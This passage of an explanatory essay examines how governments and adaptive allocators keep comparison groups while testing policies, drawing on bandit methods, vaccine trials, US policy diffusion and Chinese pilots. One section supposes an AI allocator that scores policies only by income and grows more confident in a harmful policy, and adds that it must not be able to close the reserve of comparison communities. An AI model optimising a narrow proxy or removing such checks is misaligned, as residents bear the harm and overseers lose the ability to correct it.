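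Kasy and Sautmann tested the method in simulations based on three published experiments from development economics, each with 100,000 repetitions. The table shows how often each method identified the best option when the trial ran in ten waves.

| Success rates in the original experiment | Equal split | Thompson sampling | Exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly evenly spaced | 93.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
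| Two close leaders | 74.9% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| Several options, with the best close together | 52.9% | 58.9% | 59.2% |

Most of the gain came from adapting at all. Exploration sampling had a small advantage over Thompson sampling, but participants fared worse under it during the trial. In the first experiment, the average loss per person was 7.0 percentage points under exploration sampling, 4.2 under Thompson sampling, and 17.8 under an equal split.

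The method also worked in the field. In June 2019, the non-profit Precision Agriculture for Development tested six kinds of automated call to find the best way to enrol Indian rice farmers in a phone advice service. It called 10,000 numbers in 17 waves and counted a call as successful if the farmer answered five questions.

| Call | Text message beforehand | Calls made | Success rate | Probability of being best |
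|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | 1 hour | 3,931 | 19.3% | 75.4% |
| 6:30 pm | 24 hours | 1,485 | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| 10 am | 24 hours | 2,234 | 17.9% | 7.3% |
| 6:30 pm | 1 hour | 1,081 | 16.8% | 2.7% |
| 10 am | None | 903 | 16.1% | 0.9% |
| 6:30 pm | None | 366 | 14.5% | 1.1% |

About 18.0% of all calls succeeded, compared with an estimated 17.2% under an equal split, a gain of roughly 90 completed calls. But the uncertainty about the least-used call was three times as large as for the leader. In the last two rows, the call with the lower success rate has a slightly higher chance of being the best because the researchers knew less about it.

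The original paper included a theorem that no other method giving the best option half the sample in the long run could reduce the expected loss from a wrong final choice faster than the paper's method. Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021) found a counterexample in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*. Kasy and Sautmann accepted it in a published *Correction* (2021) and explained that their proof had neglected rare trials in which the assignments go badly wrong. If such trials do not become rarer fast enough as the sample grows, they determine how often the method picks the wrong option. The corrected theorem covers only how quickly the researchers' beliefs settle on the best option.

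The counterexample matters little for a choice among six phone calls because it needs more than 10³⁴⁷ options, although Kasy and Sautmann think that counterexamples with fewer options probably exist. The correction also does not change the simulation results. A ministry has more reason to worry that exploration sampling ignores the participants' own outcomes. Kasy and Sautmann consider this justified if the trial is small compared with the population, but a trial that includes all forty districts is not small. The method also keeps the comparison groups only until the trial ends, when everyone moves to the winning option.

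### Placebo groups after the vaccines worked

The Covid-19 vaccine trials faced the same problem once they had shown that a vaccine worked. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* (Baden, El Sahly and colleagues, 2024) reports that Moderna's vaccine was 93.2% effective over a median follow-up of 5.3 months. American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020. Experts no longer doubted the short-term benefit, but nobody knew how long protection would last or whether harms would appear later. Answering those questions reliably would have meant keeping thousands of volunteers on placebo during a pandemic.

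The main argument for offering everyone the vaccine was that volunteers would otherwise fall ill and die unnecessarily. *Vaccine trials during a pandemic* adds that these volunteers had taken risks to test it. *The ethics of clinical research in the era of COVID-19* notes that the protocols of three major trials also allowed placebo recipients to learn what they had received if they became eligible for an authorised vaccine and wanted to leave. Keeping placebo recipients in the trials was difficult anyway, because they could get vaccinated elsewhere.

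An expert group at the World Health Organization argued for keeping placebo groups while this was still feasible and ethical, because randomised comparisons give the most reliable evidence on how long protection lasts and on long-term safety. *A new definition for global bioethics* reports that the group also supported new placebo trials in countries without access to the authorised vaccines. The group described those vaccines as still investigational, which the paper calls misleading because millions of people were already receiving them.

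Follmann, Fintzi and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover*, proposed a compromise in which the placebo group would later get the vaccine and the vaccine group would get dummy injections, without anyone learning which they had received first. No unvaccinated group would remain, but researchers could still compare two randomly chosen groups vaccinated at different times. If protection fades, the group vaccinated first should start to have more cases than the group vaccinated later.

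Their example starts with 25 cases in the vaccine group and 125 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevents 80% of cases. The table shows two possible results after the crossover.

| | Before | After, if protection lasts | After, if it fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, vaccinated first | 25 | 41 | 53 |
| Cases, vaccinated later | 125 (on placebo) | 39 | 9 |
| Estimated cases without vaccine | – | 39 × 125/25 = 195 | 9 × 125/25 = 45 |
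| Efficacy for those vaccinated first | 80% | 1 − 41/195 = 79% | 1 − 53/45 = −18% |

In the third row, researchers assume that the newly vaccinated get the same 80% protection that the first group had when newly vaccinated. They can then estimate how many cases an unvaccinated group would have had, even if infections become more or less common. A new variant that evades the vaccine would undermine this assumption.

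The crossover design is much better at detecting fading protection than at detecting harm. With 200 expected placebo cases in each period, a crossover trial has a 93% chance of detecting a fall in efficacy from 90% to 75%, compared with 90% for a trial that keeps its placebo group. But if the vaccine came to double the risk of disease in a subgroup with 25 expected placebo cases in each period, the crossover trial would have only a 31% chance of detecting this, compared with 81% for the trial that keeps its placebo group. Researchers can detect fading by comparing two groups they observe, but to show that vaccinated people do worse than unvaccinated ones, they have to estimate the disease rate in the missing unvaccinated group from a small number of cases.

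Few trials followed the proposal. Of the trials supported by one large American research network, only PREVENT-19 used a blinded crossover, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*. Participants in Moderna's trial learned which injection they had received, and 12,649 people from the placebo group then took the vaccine. Follmann and colleagues had warned that people who learn they are already protected might stop wearing masks, and that this could make the vaccine's protection appear to fade.

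Moderna's trial still provided some evidence on how long protection lasted. While the Delta variant dominated in autumn 2021, there were 7.8 cases per 1,000 person-months among those vaccinated first and 5.8 among the original placebo group, who were vaccinated later. The first rate is about 35% higher (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 72%), which suggests that protection had faded. Part of the difference may have arisen because more of the placebo group had already caught the virus, leaving fewer susceptible people in it.

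The comparison then shrank again because most participants took a booster. During the Delta wave, more than 10,000 people in each group had not yet had one. At the start of the first Omicron wave, only about 1,600 in each group were still unboosted, and the two groups had similar infection rates.

Baden and colleagues found no new safety concerns up to April 2023, and investigators attributed none of the 50 deaths after a booster to the vaccine. But these were judgements about individual cases. An investigator may recognise a rare and unusual reaction, but needs an unvaccinated comparison group to detect a slight increase in something common, such as heart attacks. The two groups were also first vaccinated only about five months apart, so a harm that took years to develop would have appeared in one group only about five months before the other.

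## What the record of governments shows

Few governments plan comparison groups as carefully as medical researchers do. Most comparison groups for public policies exist because some places adopt a policy later than others or never adopt it. Whether governments lose these groups depends on how fast and how widely policies spread.

### How policies spread among American states

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) tracks the year in which each of the 48 contiguous states adopted each of 602 policies, from the 1950s to 2020. Of these policies, 549 came from a political science database and 53 from economics papers.

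On average, a policy spread to about half of the states, and about twenty years passed between its first and last recorded adoption. The table shows how far policies had spread by their tenth year, grouped by when the first state adopted them.

| Adopting states by year 10 | 1950s–70s (148 policies) | 1980s–90s (167 policies) | 2000s–10s (46 policies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 57% | 54% | 33% |
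| 11–20 | 24% | 22% | 37% |
| 21–30 | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 31 or more | 9% | 13% | 15% |

Even in the latest period, 85% of policies were still missing from at least 18 states after ten years. These figures cover only policies that span at least ten years, so they may omit some that reached every state sooner.

Policies spread faster than they used to. In the early decades, a state without a given policy had about a 3% chance of adopting it each year, compared with about 5% more recently. At a constant 3%, half of the remaining states would adopt the policy within 23 years, and at 5%, within 14 years. Both are far slower than in the earlier example of a late harm, where the group without the policy halved every three years.

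Some policies spread much faster than average. Federal funding for Medicaid, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, began in 1966. Twenty-six states joined within a year and nearly all within four, so evaluators soon had almost no states left for comparison. States can also copy a policy quickly without studying it carefully. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, reports that ten states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

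DellaVigna and Kim also examined what predicts adoption. For each state without a policy, they counted the adopters among the nearest third of states and compared this count with the number expected if the policy spread at random. Suppose 16 states have adopted a policy. If 5 of them are among a state's 15 nearest neighbours, the measure is about 0, because random spread would also give about 5. If 10 are, the measure is close to 1. They repeated the comparison for states with similar populations and economies, states with similar presidential votes, and states under the same party's control. The table shows how strongly each measure predicted adoption.

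| Adoption by states with similar | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of state government | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

When a measure goes from 0 to 1, the odds of adoption multiply by e raised to the number in the table. For party control, in states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, that factor grew from about 1.1 in the 1970s to 1.9 in the 2010s.

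These are correlations, and neighbouring states may adopt the same law because they have the same problem. The evidence on party control is stronger. DellaVigna and Kim's estimate of its importance in the last two decades hardly changed when they accounted for voters' opinions and for migration between states. They also found that since 1990, when one party has gained full control of a state, the yearly chance of adopting that party's kind of policy has risen by about 2 percentage points relative to the other party's kind. They found no such effect between 1950 and 1989.

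Good results do not seem to make a policy's spread less partisan. Among policies that economists had evaluated, party control predicted the spread of effective and ineffective ones about equally well in the last two decades.

### Comparison groups along party lines

When one party's states adopt a policy and the other's refuse, evaluators may keep a comparison group for many years. The Affordable Care Act originally required every state to open Medicaid in 2014 to adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line, but the Supreme Court made this expansion optional in 2012. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) lists ten states, home to about a quarter of American adults, that had still not expanded by 2024. Money and need do not explain the refusals well, since the federal government pays at least 90% of the cost, and DellaVigna and Kim found that the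 expansion would have benefited a larger share of the population in the states that refused than in those that adopted it.

Researchers have used these states as a comparison group to study the effects of the expansion. Baker and colleagues cite two studies which found that it reduced deaths among the low-income adults it was meant to help. If those studies are right, this knowledge came from a comparison in which people in the refusing states faced a higher risk of death, although nobody had asked them to take part.

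The refusing states also differ from the others. Seven of the ten are in the South, compared with four of the 22 that expanded in 2014. Stone and colleagues add that the states that expanded generally have more generous health and welfare policies. A constant difference does not bias the comparison, because evaluators compare changes rather than levels. But party can also affect the changes. In the first reading example, scores rose by 5 points in the adopting districts and by 4 elsewhere. Suppose one party ran all the adopting districts and also cut class sizes that year, which added 1 point. The reading programme would then have had no effect. Such coincidences are likely, because a party that has just won full control of a state tends to pass several of its favoured policies. Having more non-adopting states does not remove this bias.

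Evaluators can improve the match with a synthetic control, a mix of non-adopting states weighted so that their combined past results resemble the adopter's. This still requires non-adopters, and a good match in the past does not guarantee one in the future. Party division therefore tends to preserve comparison groups while making them less reliable.

### Comparing early and late adopters

States that have not yet adopted a policy can also serve as a comparison group, and may resemble the early adopters more closely than states that never adopt do. In an invented example, state A adopts a reading programme in year 2, state B adopts it in year 3, and state C never does.

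| State | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 (programme) | 69 (programme) |
| B | 50 | 54 | 58 (programme) |
| C | 55 | 59 | 61 |

Scores in B and C both rose by 4 points between years 1 and 2, so the programme's effect in A's first year was 5 − 4 = 1 point. C's score rose by 6 points between years 1 and 3. If A and B would have gained as much without the programme, the effect was 9 − 6 = 3 points in A's second year and 8 − 6 = 2 points in B's first year.

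Now suppose C also adopts in year 3. Evaluators can still estimate A's first-year effect, but they no longer have a state whose score shows how much of the later gains would have happened anyway. They can tell only that the programme's effect in year 3 was 1 point larger in A than in B. If they assumed that the programme has the same first-year effect everywhere, they would subtract A's first-year effect of 1 point from B's 8-point gain, conclude that scores would have risen by 7 points anyway, and estimate A's second-year effect at 2 points instead of 3.

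*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) warns that standard regressions often make assumptions of this kind without the researcher noticing. These regressions also use what it calls "forbidden comparisons", which treat earlier adopters as if the policy had not affected them. Between years 2 and 3, A and B both gained 4 points, so this comparison suggests that the programme did nothing for B, but 2 of A's 4 points came from the programme's growing effect.

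With only states A and B, the simplest standard regression estimates

(A's first-year effect) + ½ (B's first-year effect) − ½ (A's second-year effect) = 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5.

This estimate is smaller than any of the three actual effects, because A's second-year effect counts negatively. If the programme had lowered A's score by 10 points in its second year, the regression would have given 1 + 1 + 5 = +7, so a serious late harm would have made the programme look better.

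Such errors have affected real estimates. Borusyak and colleagues re-examined a study of how much of a tax rebate American households spent. They estimated that households spent about 8% to 11% of the rebate in the first quarter, compared with the original 16% to 23%. The original method gave too much weight to the first week, when spending was highest, and negative weight to some later effects.

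Better methods avoid forbidden comparisons by estimating the general trend only from places without the policy. This is impossible for years when every place has the policy. If the first state adopts it in 2000 and the last in 2012, evaluators can study up to twelve years of exposure this way. A harm that takes fifteen years to appear would emerge in 2015 at the earliest, when no state without the policy is left for comparison.

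### Estimates from the past alone

Stone and colleagues explain that even if every place has the policy, evaluators can use an interrupted time series to measure a jump at adoption and a change in slope afterwards, provided the old trend would otherwise have continued. In the example, B's score rose by 4 points between years 1 and 2, so the old trend predicts 58 for year 3. B did score 58, so evaluators would find no effect. They would miss the 2 points the programme added because general progress had slowed from 4 points a year to 2, which only C's score shows directly.

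Evaluators can do better if places adopted at different times, because they can fit a separate series for each group of adopters and average the results. If states that adopted in 2010, 2013 and 2016 all show a jump in their own year of adoption, a single national event is an unlikely explanation. Gradual effects remain harder to detect. If progress is slowing nationwide, every group's scores will rise more slowly after adoption than before, whatever the policy does.

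### Waiting for someone else to test

The methods above need one government to try a policy before others do, and governments have reasons to avoid going first. Suppose a trial costs a district 4 units and has a 50% chance of revealing a policy worth 10 units to every district that adopts it. A district on its own would run the trial, because it expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 unit. But if its neighbour runs the trial, the district can expect to gain 5 units without bearing the cost, so each would rather wait for the other. If the trial cost 6 units, no district would run it for its own benefit alone, even though forty districts together could expect to gain 200 units from the result.

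Strumpf modelled this problem, known as free-riding, using two regions that choose between an old policy with a known payoff and a new one with an uncertain payoff. The more strongly the new policy's payoffs in the two regions are correlated, the more each region can learn from the other and the more tempted it is to wait. A central government takes both regions' benefits into account, but Strumpf assumes that it must give both the same policy. Unless the new policy looks extremely good or bad from the start, the central government tests more than separate regions would if the correlation is high, and less if it is low. Separate regions may also test more when there are several new policies, because each can learn more by trying a different one.

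In this model, a central test puts both regions on the new policy at once, so it has no comparison group. The test is still informative because the old policy's payoff is known and constant. A ministry would learn much less from such a test if its students' scores rose and fell for unrelated reasons.

Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, reject the assumption that centralised governments apply the same policy everywhere, since even highly centralised ones often treat regions differently. They cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 British pilot schemes in five years. The survey warned that "the supply of suitable 'untouched' localities may soon be exhausted", so a government can also run short of comparison groups by testing many policies at once.

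In Cai and Treisman's model, separate districts run too few policy trials and a central government usually runs too many. A candidate for national office needs only a majority of districts, and can promise to run risky trials in the others. Suppose there are three districts, and a trial in one would leave that district 4 units worse off on balance but bring each of the other two an expected gain of 1.6. The trial would do more harm than good overall, but a candidate who promised it could win two of the three districts. As the number of districts grows, the share in which the central government runs trials approaches half. An even split would give evaluators a precise comparison, but the trials would be in the districts whose votes the winner did not need.

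### A prize that ends the comparison

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two districts that each choose whether to test a policy and which one to test. A successful policy is worth 1 unit, but a district that copies its neighbour's policy loses c units because the policy suits the neighbour better.

Suppose a test costs 0.30 units and succeeds with probability 0.4, and the neighbour is already testing. If the districts want exactly the same thing, c is 0, and a district's own test helps only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. This has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the expected gain is less than the cost and the district prefers to wait. If c is above 0, the district's own test also saves it c units whenever both tests succeed, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. Testing is then worthwhile if

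0.24 + 0.16c ≥ 0.30,

or in other words if c is at least 0.375.

Differing preferences reduce free-riding between two districts, but they also make each district's results less useful to the other. Moderately similar districts may even exaggerate their differences. Each tests a policy further from its neighbour's preferences than its own favourite is, so that the neighbour has to run its own test. Both would be better off if each tested its favourite policy, but neither can commit to doing so. If the districts are more similar than this, only one of them tests a policy.

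Callander and Harstad's remedy is a tournament in which a central government later imposes one district's policy on both. It picks a successful policy over a failed one and, if they did equally well, the one closer to the typical voter's preference. A district that does not test may then be forced to adopt its neighbour's policy even if that policy failed. With an equal chance of winning a tie, the condition in the example becomes

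0.24 + 0.20c ≥ 0.30,

so both districts test if c is at least 0.30 instead of 0.375. The tournament can also lead districts to test policies that suit both, because moderate policies are more likely to win. If tests succeed more than half the time, however, it weakens the incentive to test, since a district may have to give up a policy that worked.

According to Andrews (2015), Callander sees the Affordable Care Act as an example of this process, because Congress adopted the main elements of a successful reform in Massachusetts. But the prize in the tournament is that everyone else must adopt the winning policy, which leaves no comparison group. This loses no information in the model, because the tests have already shown for certain which policies succeed, but in practice a policy might win by luck or do harm later. If the Supreme Court had not made the Medicaid expansion optional, researchers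 would have had no states without the expansion to use as a comparison.

A small reserve need not spoil the prize. Suppose each district in the example has a 10% chance of having to keep its own policy whatever happens. In that case it cannot copy its neighbour, so it gains from its own test whenever that test succeeds. The condition becomes

0.9 × (0.24 + 0.20c) + 0.1 × 0.40 ≥ 0.30,

and c has to be only about 0.24. At least in this simple model, the reserve makes districts more willing to test.

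### Pilots in China

China's central government has long tested policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such pilots between 1980 and 2020. About 54% became national policy. Pilots lasted 2.25 years on average before they stopped expanding or became national policy, so most were too short to reveal a harm that takes five or ten years to appear.

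In 81% of the pilots, the chosen sites were richer on average than the places left out, although official guidance called for representative sites. Local leaders with better promotion prospects took part in more pilots. Ministries assigned about 29% more pilots to provinces where their minister had previously worked. Places with recent unrest were less likely to be chosen. Wang and Yang estimate that conflicting incentives within the political hierarchy explain nearly half of the bias towards richer places.

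Officials had good reason to make their pilots succeed, since taking part in a successful one was associated with a 22% higher chance of promotion. Local governments spent about 5% more on the policy area during a pilot, but other places did not increase their spending in the same way when the policy later became national.

The central government does not seem to have corrected for such advantages. If a pilot county's land revenue doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. In the published version of the study, Wang and Yang (2025) call the government "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting pilots. Policies that went national had 74% smaller effects on economic growth in the remaining places than in the pilot sites.

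Early pilot sites can be misleading, as one long pilot shows. Between 2003 and 2013, more than 1,100 counties joined a reform that let provinces deal with them directly instead of through prefectures. The first counties were relatively rich and gained from the reform, but poorer counties did worse under it. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out across the country. The government never extended the reform nationwide, but a decision based on the first sites alone would have favoured it.

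Unsuccessful pilots may leave a small comparison group by accident. The government explicitly cancels only a few of them, and they usually stop expanding instead. Some places may therefore continue with a policy that the rest of the country never adopted, although the documents do not show how faithfully they follow it.

Rivalry between officials also preserves variety. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced Chinese policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. They found that cities were less likely to copy each other if their leaders were competing for promotion. For example, Shanghai held auctions to ration car licence plates, while Beijing used a lottery. A policy's adoption rate fell by about 40% after the official who created it left. This suggests that policies spread partly because somebody promotes them, and that a good one can stop spreading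 for reasons unrelated to its results.

This variety has shrunk since 2013. The average central directive now reaches nearly three times as many prefectures as before, and local governments are twice as likely to copy its wording exactly. Luo and colleagues estimate that the resulting poor fit between industrial policies and local conditions costs China ¥400 billion in lost output. This estimate does not include the loss from having fewer differences to learn from.

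### Mistakes that leave no record

These records cannot show how often a government abandoned a policy that was better than the one it kept. DellaVigna and Kim's data do not include repeals, and they include information on how well a policy worked for only a small share of the 602. Wang and Yang report that 46% of pilots did not lead to a national policy, but they do not know how those policies would have performed nationwide. Neither study covers ideas that officials dropped before any state adopted them or any ministry took them up.

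Known reversals are a poor guide too, because people usually discover such a mistake where somebody has kept or revived the alternative. The rate of such mistakes among policies that disappeared completely could be much lower or much higher.

This unknown rate largely determines whether a reserved comparison group is worth keeping. In the earlier calculation, halving the chance that the rejected policy was better, from 10% to 5%, delayed the break-even point by about nine years. A government could estimate the chance by retesting a random sample of its rejected policies alongside the current ones. If 3 of 30 proved better, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%.

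## Where communities differ from arms

Retesting rejected policies, like the earlier calculations for a reserved comparison group, relies on the assumption that each community's result is evidence about its own policy alone. That assumption suits slot machines. A machine's payout doesn't depend on what other gamblers play, the payout is exactly what the gambler wants, and only the gambler loses money on a bad machine. All three conditions can fail in communities.

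### Neighbours and movers

Suppose a city has 100 young job seekers and 60 vacancies, and a programme coaches half of the job seekers. Without the programme, 30 people in each half would find work. With it, 35 of the coached and 25 of the uncoached find work. Their success rates are 70% and 50%, an apparent gain of 20 percentage points, but the total in work is still 60, and coaching all 100 would not change it.

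Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) designed a French trial to detect this, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* For each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly set the share of young, educated job seekers who would get help finding work: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then chose the individuals at random. Markets where nobody got help showed how people fared without competition from assisted job seekers. After eight months, those who got help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gain was temporary, and the researchers found that it came partly at other job seekers' expense, especially in weak labour markets. The programme had very little net benefit.

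Interference can also hide a real effect. If comparison districts copy half of what makes a reading programme work, a 1-point benefit looks like half a point, and the ministry needs about four times as many districts to measure it equally well. Trade can bias the estimate in either direction, because a town that prospers under a new policy may buy more from its neighbours or take their customers.

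Migration can even reverse the ranking. Suppose district A follows policy A, district B follows policy B, and each has 100 residents. In both, 60 residents score 70 on a measure of well-being, whatever the policy. The other 40 score 50 under policy A and 30 under policy B, so policy A is better by 8 points on average. Some of the 40 dissatisfied residents of district B then move to district A, where they score 50.

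| Residents who leave B | Current residents of A | Current residents of B | Original residents of A | Original residents of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 54 | 62 | 54 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 58 |
| All 40 | 58.6 | 70 | 62 | 62 |

When all 40 leave, the worse policy appears 11 points better because the people who did badly under it are no longer counted there. Researchers can avoid this reversal by tracking the original residents even after they move. That comparison still understates A's advantage, since the movers now benefit from A, but it does not make B look better than A. The departures are also informative if researchers compare them with departures from district A, since people also move for jobs and cheaper housing.

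### Blocks of neighbours

A government can limit interference by keeping its comparison communities together. Suppose forty districts lie in a ring and each district's programme affects its two neighbours. If the ministry scatters four reserved districts around the ring, each borders districts on the new programme. If it reserves four adjacent districts, the middle two have only reserved neighbours. But adjacent districts often share employers, weather and local news, so four of them provide less independent evidence than four scattered ones would without interference.

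*Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (Jia, Frazier and Kallus, 2024) studies this problem for an allocator that assigns policies to many units in each round. Each unit's outcome may depend on every other unit's policy, but the influence fades with distance. Conditions may otherwise vary in any way between units and rounds. The allocator's regret is its average loss per unit compared with giving every unit the best single policy throughout.

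One solution is a switchback, in which everyone has the same policy in each round and the policy changes between rounds, so there is no interference from neighbours on a different policy. With k policies and T rounds, the expected regret is of order √(kT), apart from logarithmic factors. Jia and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a better order, however many units there are. But the actual regret can vary widely, and having 1,000 communities instead of 40 does not make an unlucky run less likely, because a switchback treats the whole country as one unit.

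Jia and colleagues instead divide the map into clusters and draw a policy for each, favouring policies that have done well. They count a community's result only if everyone within a certain distance has the same policy. With fixed boundaries, a community near a corner might have neighbours in four clusters. If a policy has a 10% chance in each cluster, all four get it with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. They therefore redraw the boundaries partly at random every round, which raises the probability to at least a fixed fraction of 10%. The expected regret is of the same order as for a switchback, but the risk of a much larger loss shrinks as the number of communities grows.

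A switchback never has a comparison group. The model also assumes that outcomes depend only on the current round's policies. That may be reasonable for a ride-hailing firm's prices, but a child who changes reading programmes keeps what the previous one taught. Clusters suit schools better, although the cluster method can make a losing policy's probability very small, so a ministry that wants a lasting comparison would have to set a minimum probability.

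Clustering need not make outcomes much worse. Faruk, Sulskis and Zheleva (2025), in *Estimating Causal Effects in Networks with Cluster-Based Bandits*, simulated interference on partly real data. Their cluster-based bandits produced higher rewards per assignment than the corresponding fixed randomised trials and estimated the effect almost as accurately.

### Precise answers to the wrong question

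Even without interference, a comparison shows only what someone measures. MacKay and Cohn (2023), in *Public Policy Experiments Without Equipoise*, describe Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment that began in 1994. It randomly assigned 4,604 low-income households with children, all in public housing, to three groups. One received counselling and vouchers usable only in low-poverty neighbourhoods, one received ordinary housing vouchers, and one received neither.

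Ludwig et al. (2012) found that, 10 to 15 years later, moving to a less poor neighbourhood had not made adults more economically self-sufficient, but had improved their physical health, mental health and self-rated well-being. A fall of 13 percentage points in neighbourhood poverty raised well-being by as much as the gap between people whose annual incomes differ by $13,000. The control group's average income was only $20,000. An allocator that scored only earnings would have found no benefit, and adding more households would only have strengthened that conclusion.

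The same error can make a harmful policy look good. Suppose an AI allocator scores policies by income, and a new policy raises income by 5 units but takes away free time and control over their lives that residents would value at 8 units, leaving them 3 units worse off. If average incomes vary between communities with a standard deviation of 10, a comparison of 20 communities on each policy estimates the gain as 5 units with a standard error of 3.2. With 500 communities on each, the standard error falls to 0.6, and the allocator becomes more confident in the harmful policy.

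A comparison group can reveal this error, but only if somebody looks at more than income. If 30% of residents under the new policy report having too little control over their lives, officials cannot tell from that figure alone whether the policy is responsible. If only 12% say so in similar communities under the old policy, the new policy probably is responsible. People who have only lived under one policy may also find it hard to say what they are missing, and the reserved communities can show them an alternative.

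If an allocator maximises income, keeping a reserve of communities on the old policy for this purpose only lowers its score. Information can raise the score only by changing which policy the allocator chooses, and a survey about control cannot change a ranking based on income. People therefore have to decide what else to measure, and the allocator must not be able to close the reserve. If they later add the survey to the score, they also need a new independent check, because a policy can improve survey answers without improving lives.

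Hedden and Raghavan examine a broader case that critics have made for variety among powerful algorithms. One objection to a single shared algorithm is that anyone it misjudges will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that, with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without work however many algorithms there are. They add that bias may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. A competitor can also profit by seeking out good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

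They find the worry about too little exploration more compelling, but not decisive. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some lower-rated results to learn, and differences between users can create more variety without anyone planning it.

These replies are weaker for an AI that assigns policies. A good policy has no fixed number of places to fill, so a mistake can put every community on the worse one. A community that must accept its assignment cannot turn to a competitor, and its residents' varied tastes do not produce varied policies. On the other hand, a government could require its allocator to explore, whereas Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would explore, partly because no planner chooses it for everyone. Using several algorithms does not correct a bad goal. Ten separate systems that all maximise income would keep more than one policy in use only while their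 income estimates favoured different policies.

### Who pays for the knowledge

The communities that produce knowledge about a policy are often not the ones that benefit from that knowledge. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, compared a decision-maker who explores alone with a free rider who watches. The explorer's regret must grow with the logarithm of time, but the free rider's can stay below a fixed limit. If the explorer uses a reliable method such as UCB, the free rider can achieve this without seeing the results, by copying whichever option the explorer has used most often.

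Free riding works only if the free rider and the explorer have the same best option. When their best options differ, Jung and colleagues prove that a free rider may need to know both the explorer's characteristics and its results to avoid the burden of exploring. Without this information, a town that sees another abandon a policy cannot tell whether the policy is bad everywhere or only in towns of that kind. A country with varied communities therefore needs several kinds of comparison groups, which raises the total burden of learning.

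An efficient allocator may put that burden on the communities that are already worst off. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies groups that share some options but not others. Suppose the old reading programme succeeds 50% of the time. Poorer districts can replace it with one that succeeds 60% of the time, while richer districts can afford one that succeeds 70% of the time. The ministry has to test the old programme enough to be sure it is worse. The number of trials needed falls with the square of the gap in success rates, so if the poorer districts would need 200 trials on their own, the richer ones would need 50.

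If the groups share their results, 200 trials are enough for both. Each trial loses 0.1 targets in a poorer district and 0.2 in a richer one, so running all 200 in the poorer districts loses the fewest.

| Arrangement | Targets lost, poorer districts | Targets lost, richer districts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Lowest total loss | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Nash bargaining | 17.5 | 5 | 22.5 |

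Under the plan with the lowest total regret, the poorer districts gain nothing from cooperating. Baek and Farias prove that, over a long horizon, every rule with the lowest possible total regret has this effect on the group whose best option is worst. One such rule is a standard version of UCB that does not take groups into account.

Baek and Farias propose dividing the burden by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the groups' gains over learning alone. In the example, the poorer districts run 175 of the trials and gain 2.5 targets, while the richer ones run 25 and gain 5. No other split gives a larger product. The total loss is 2.5 targets above the minimum. In a case study using real dosing data for the blood thinner warfarin, they found that bargaining balanced the gains between groups of patients with only a small increase in total regret. The difficulty disappears if the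 shared policy is the best one for some group, because that group then tests it without losing anything.

A fair division does not settle whether the government may withhold a better policy. Once experts agree that one policy is better, equipoise, meaning their uncertainty about which is better, can no longer justify a lottery. MacKay and Cohn defend lotteries in two other situations. In one, people have equally strong claims to a policy, stronger than those of anyone outside the study, but the government cannot yet provide it to all of them or usefully divide it. For example, Zambia's child grant paid about $12 a month to families with children under five in three very poor districts. The ministry could not afford to pay every eligible family immediately, so a lottery decided who would start in 2011 and who would wait. MacKay and Cohn argue that if the money had arrived sooner, the ministry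 should have paid the waiting families at once, even if this ruined the study.

In the other situation, nobody has a claim to the policy. Ontario's basic income pilot offered single people up to $16,989 a year, compared with at most $8,472 under the existing scheme. The province had no duty to offer everyone a programme it might not afford. It could therefore choose recipients by lot, to learn something useful, without wronging those who missed out.

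On this view, a government may not create a shortage for the sake of research. If it can afford a policy with proven benefits to which people are entitled, it should not withhold that policy from four districts to study side effects, even for a year. This rules out some reserved comparison groups that the earlier calculation would favour. The objection has less force when a policy looks better without strong evidence that it is. If early reading scores are good but experts seriously doubt that children will still read better at eighteen, the main question is still open.

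### Choosing who stays behind

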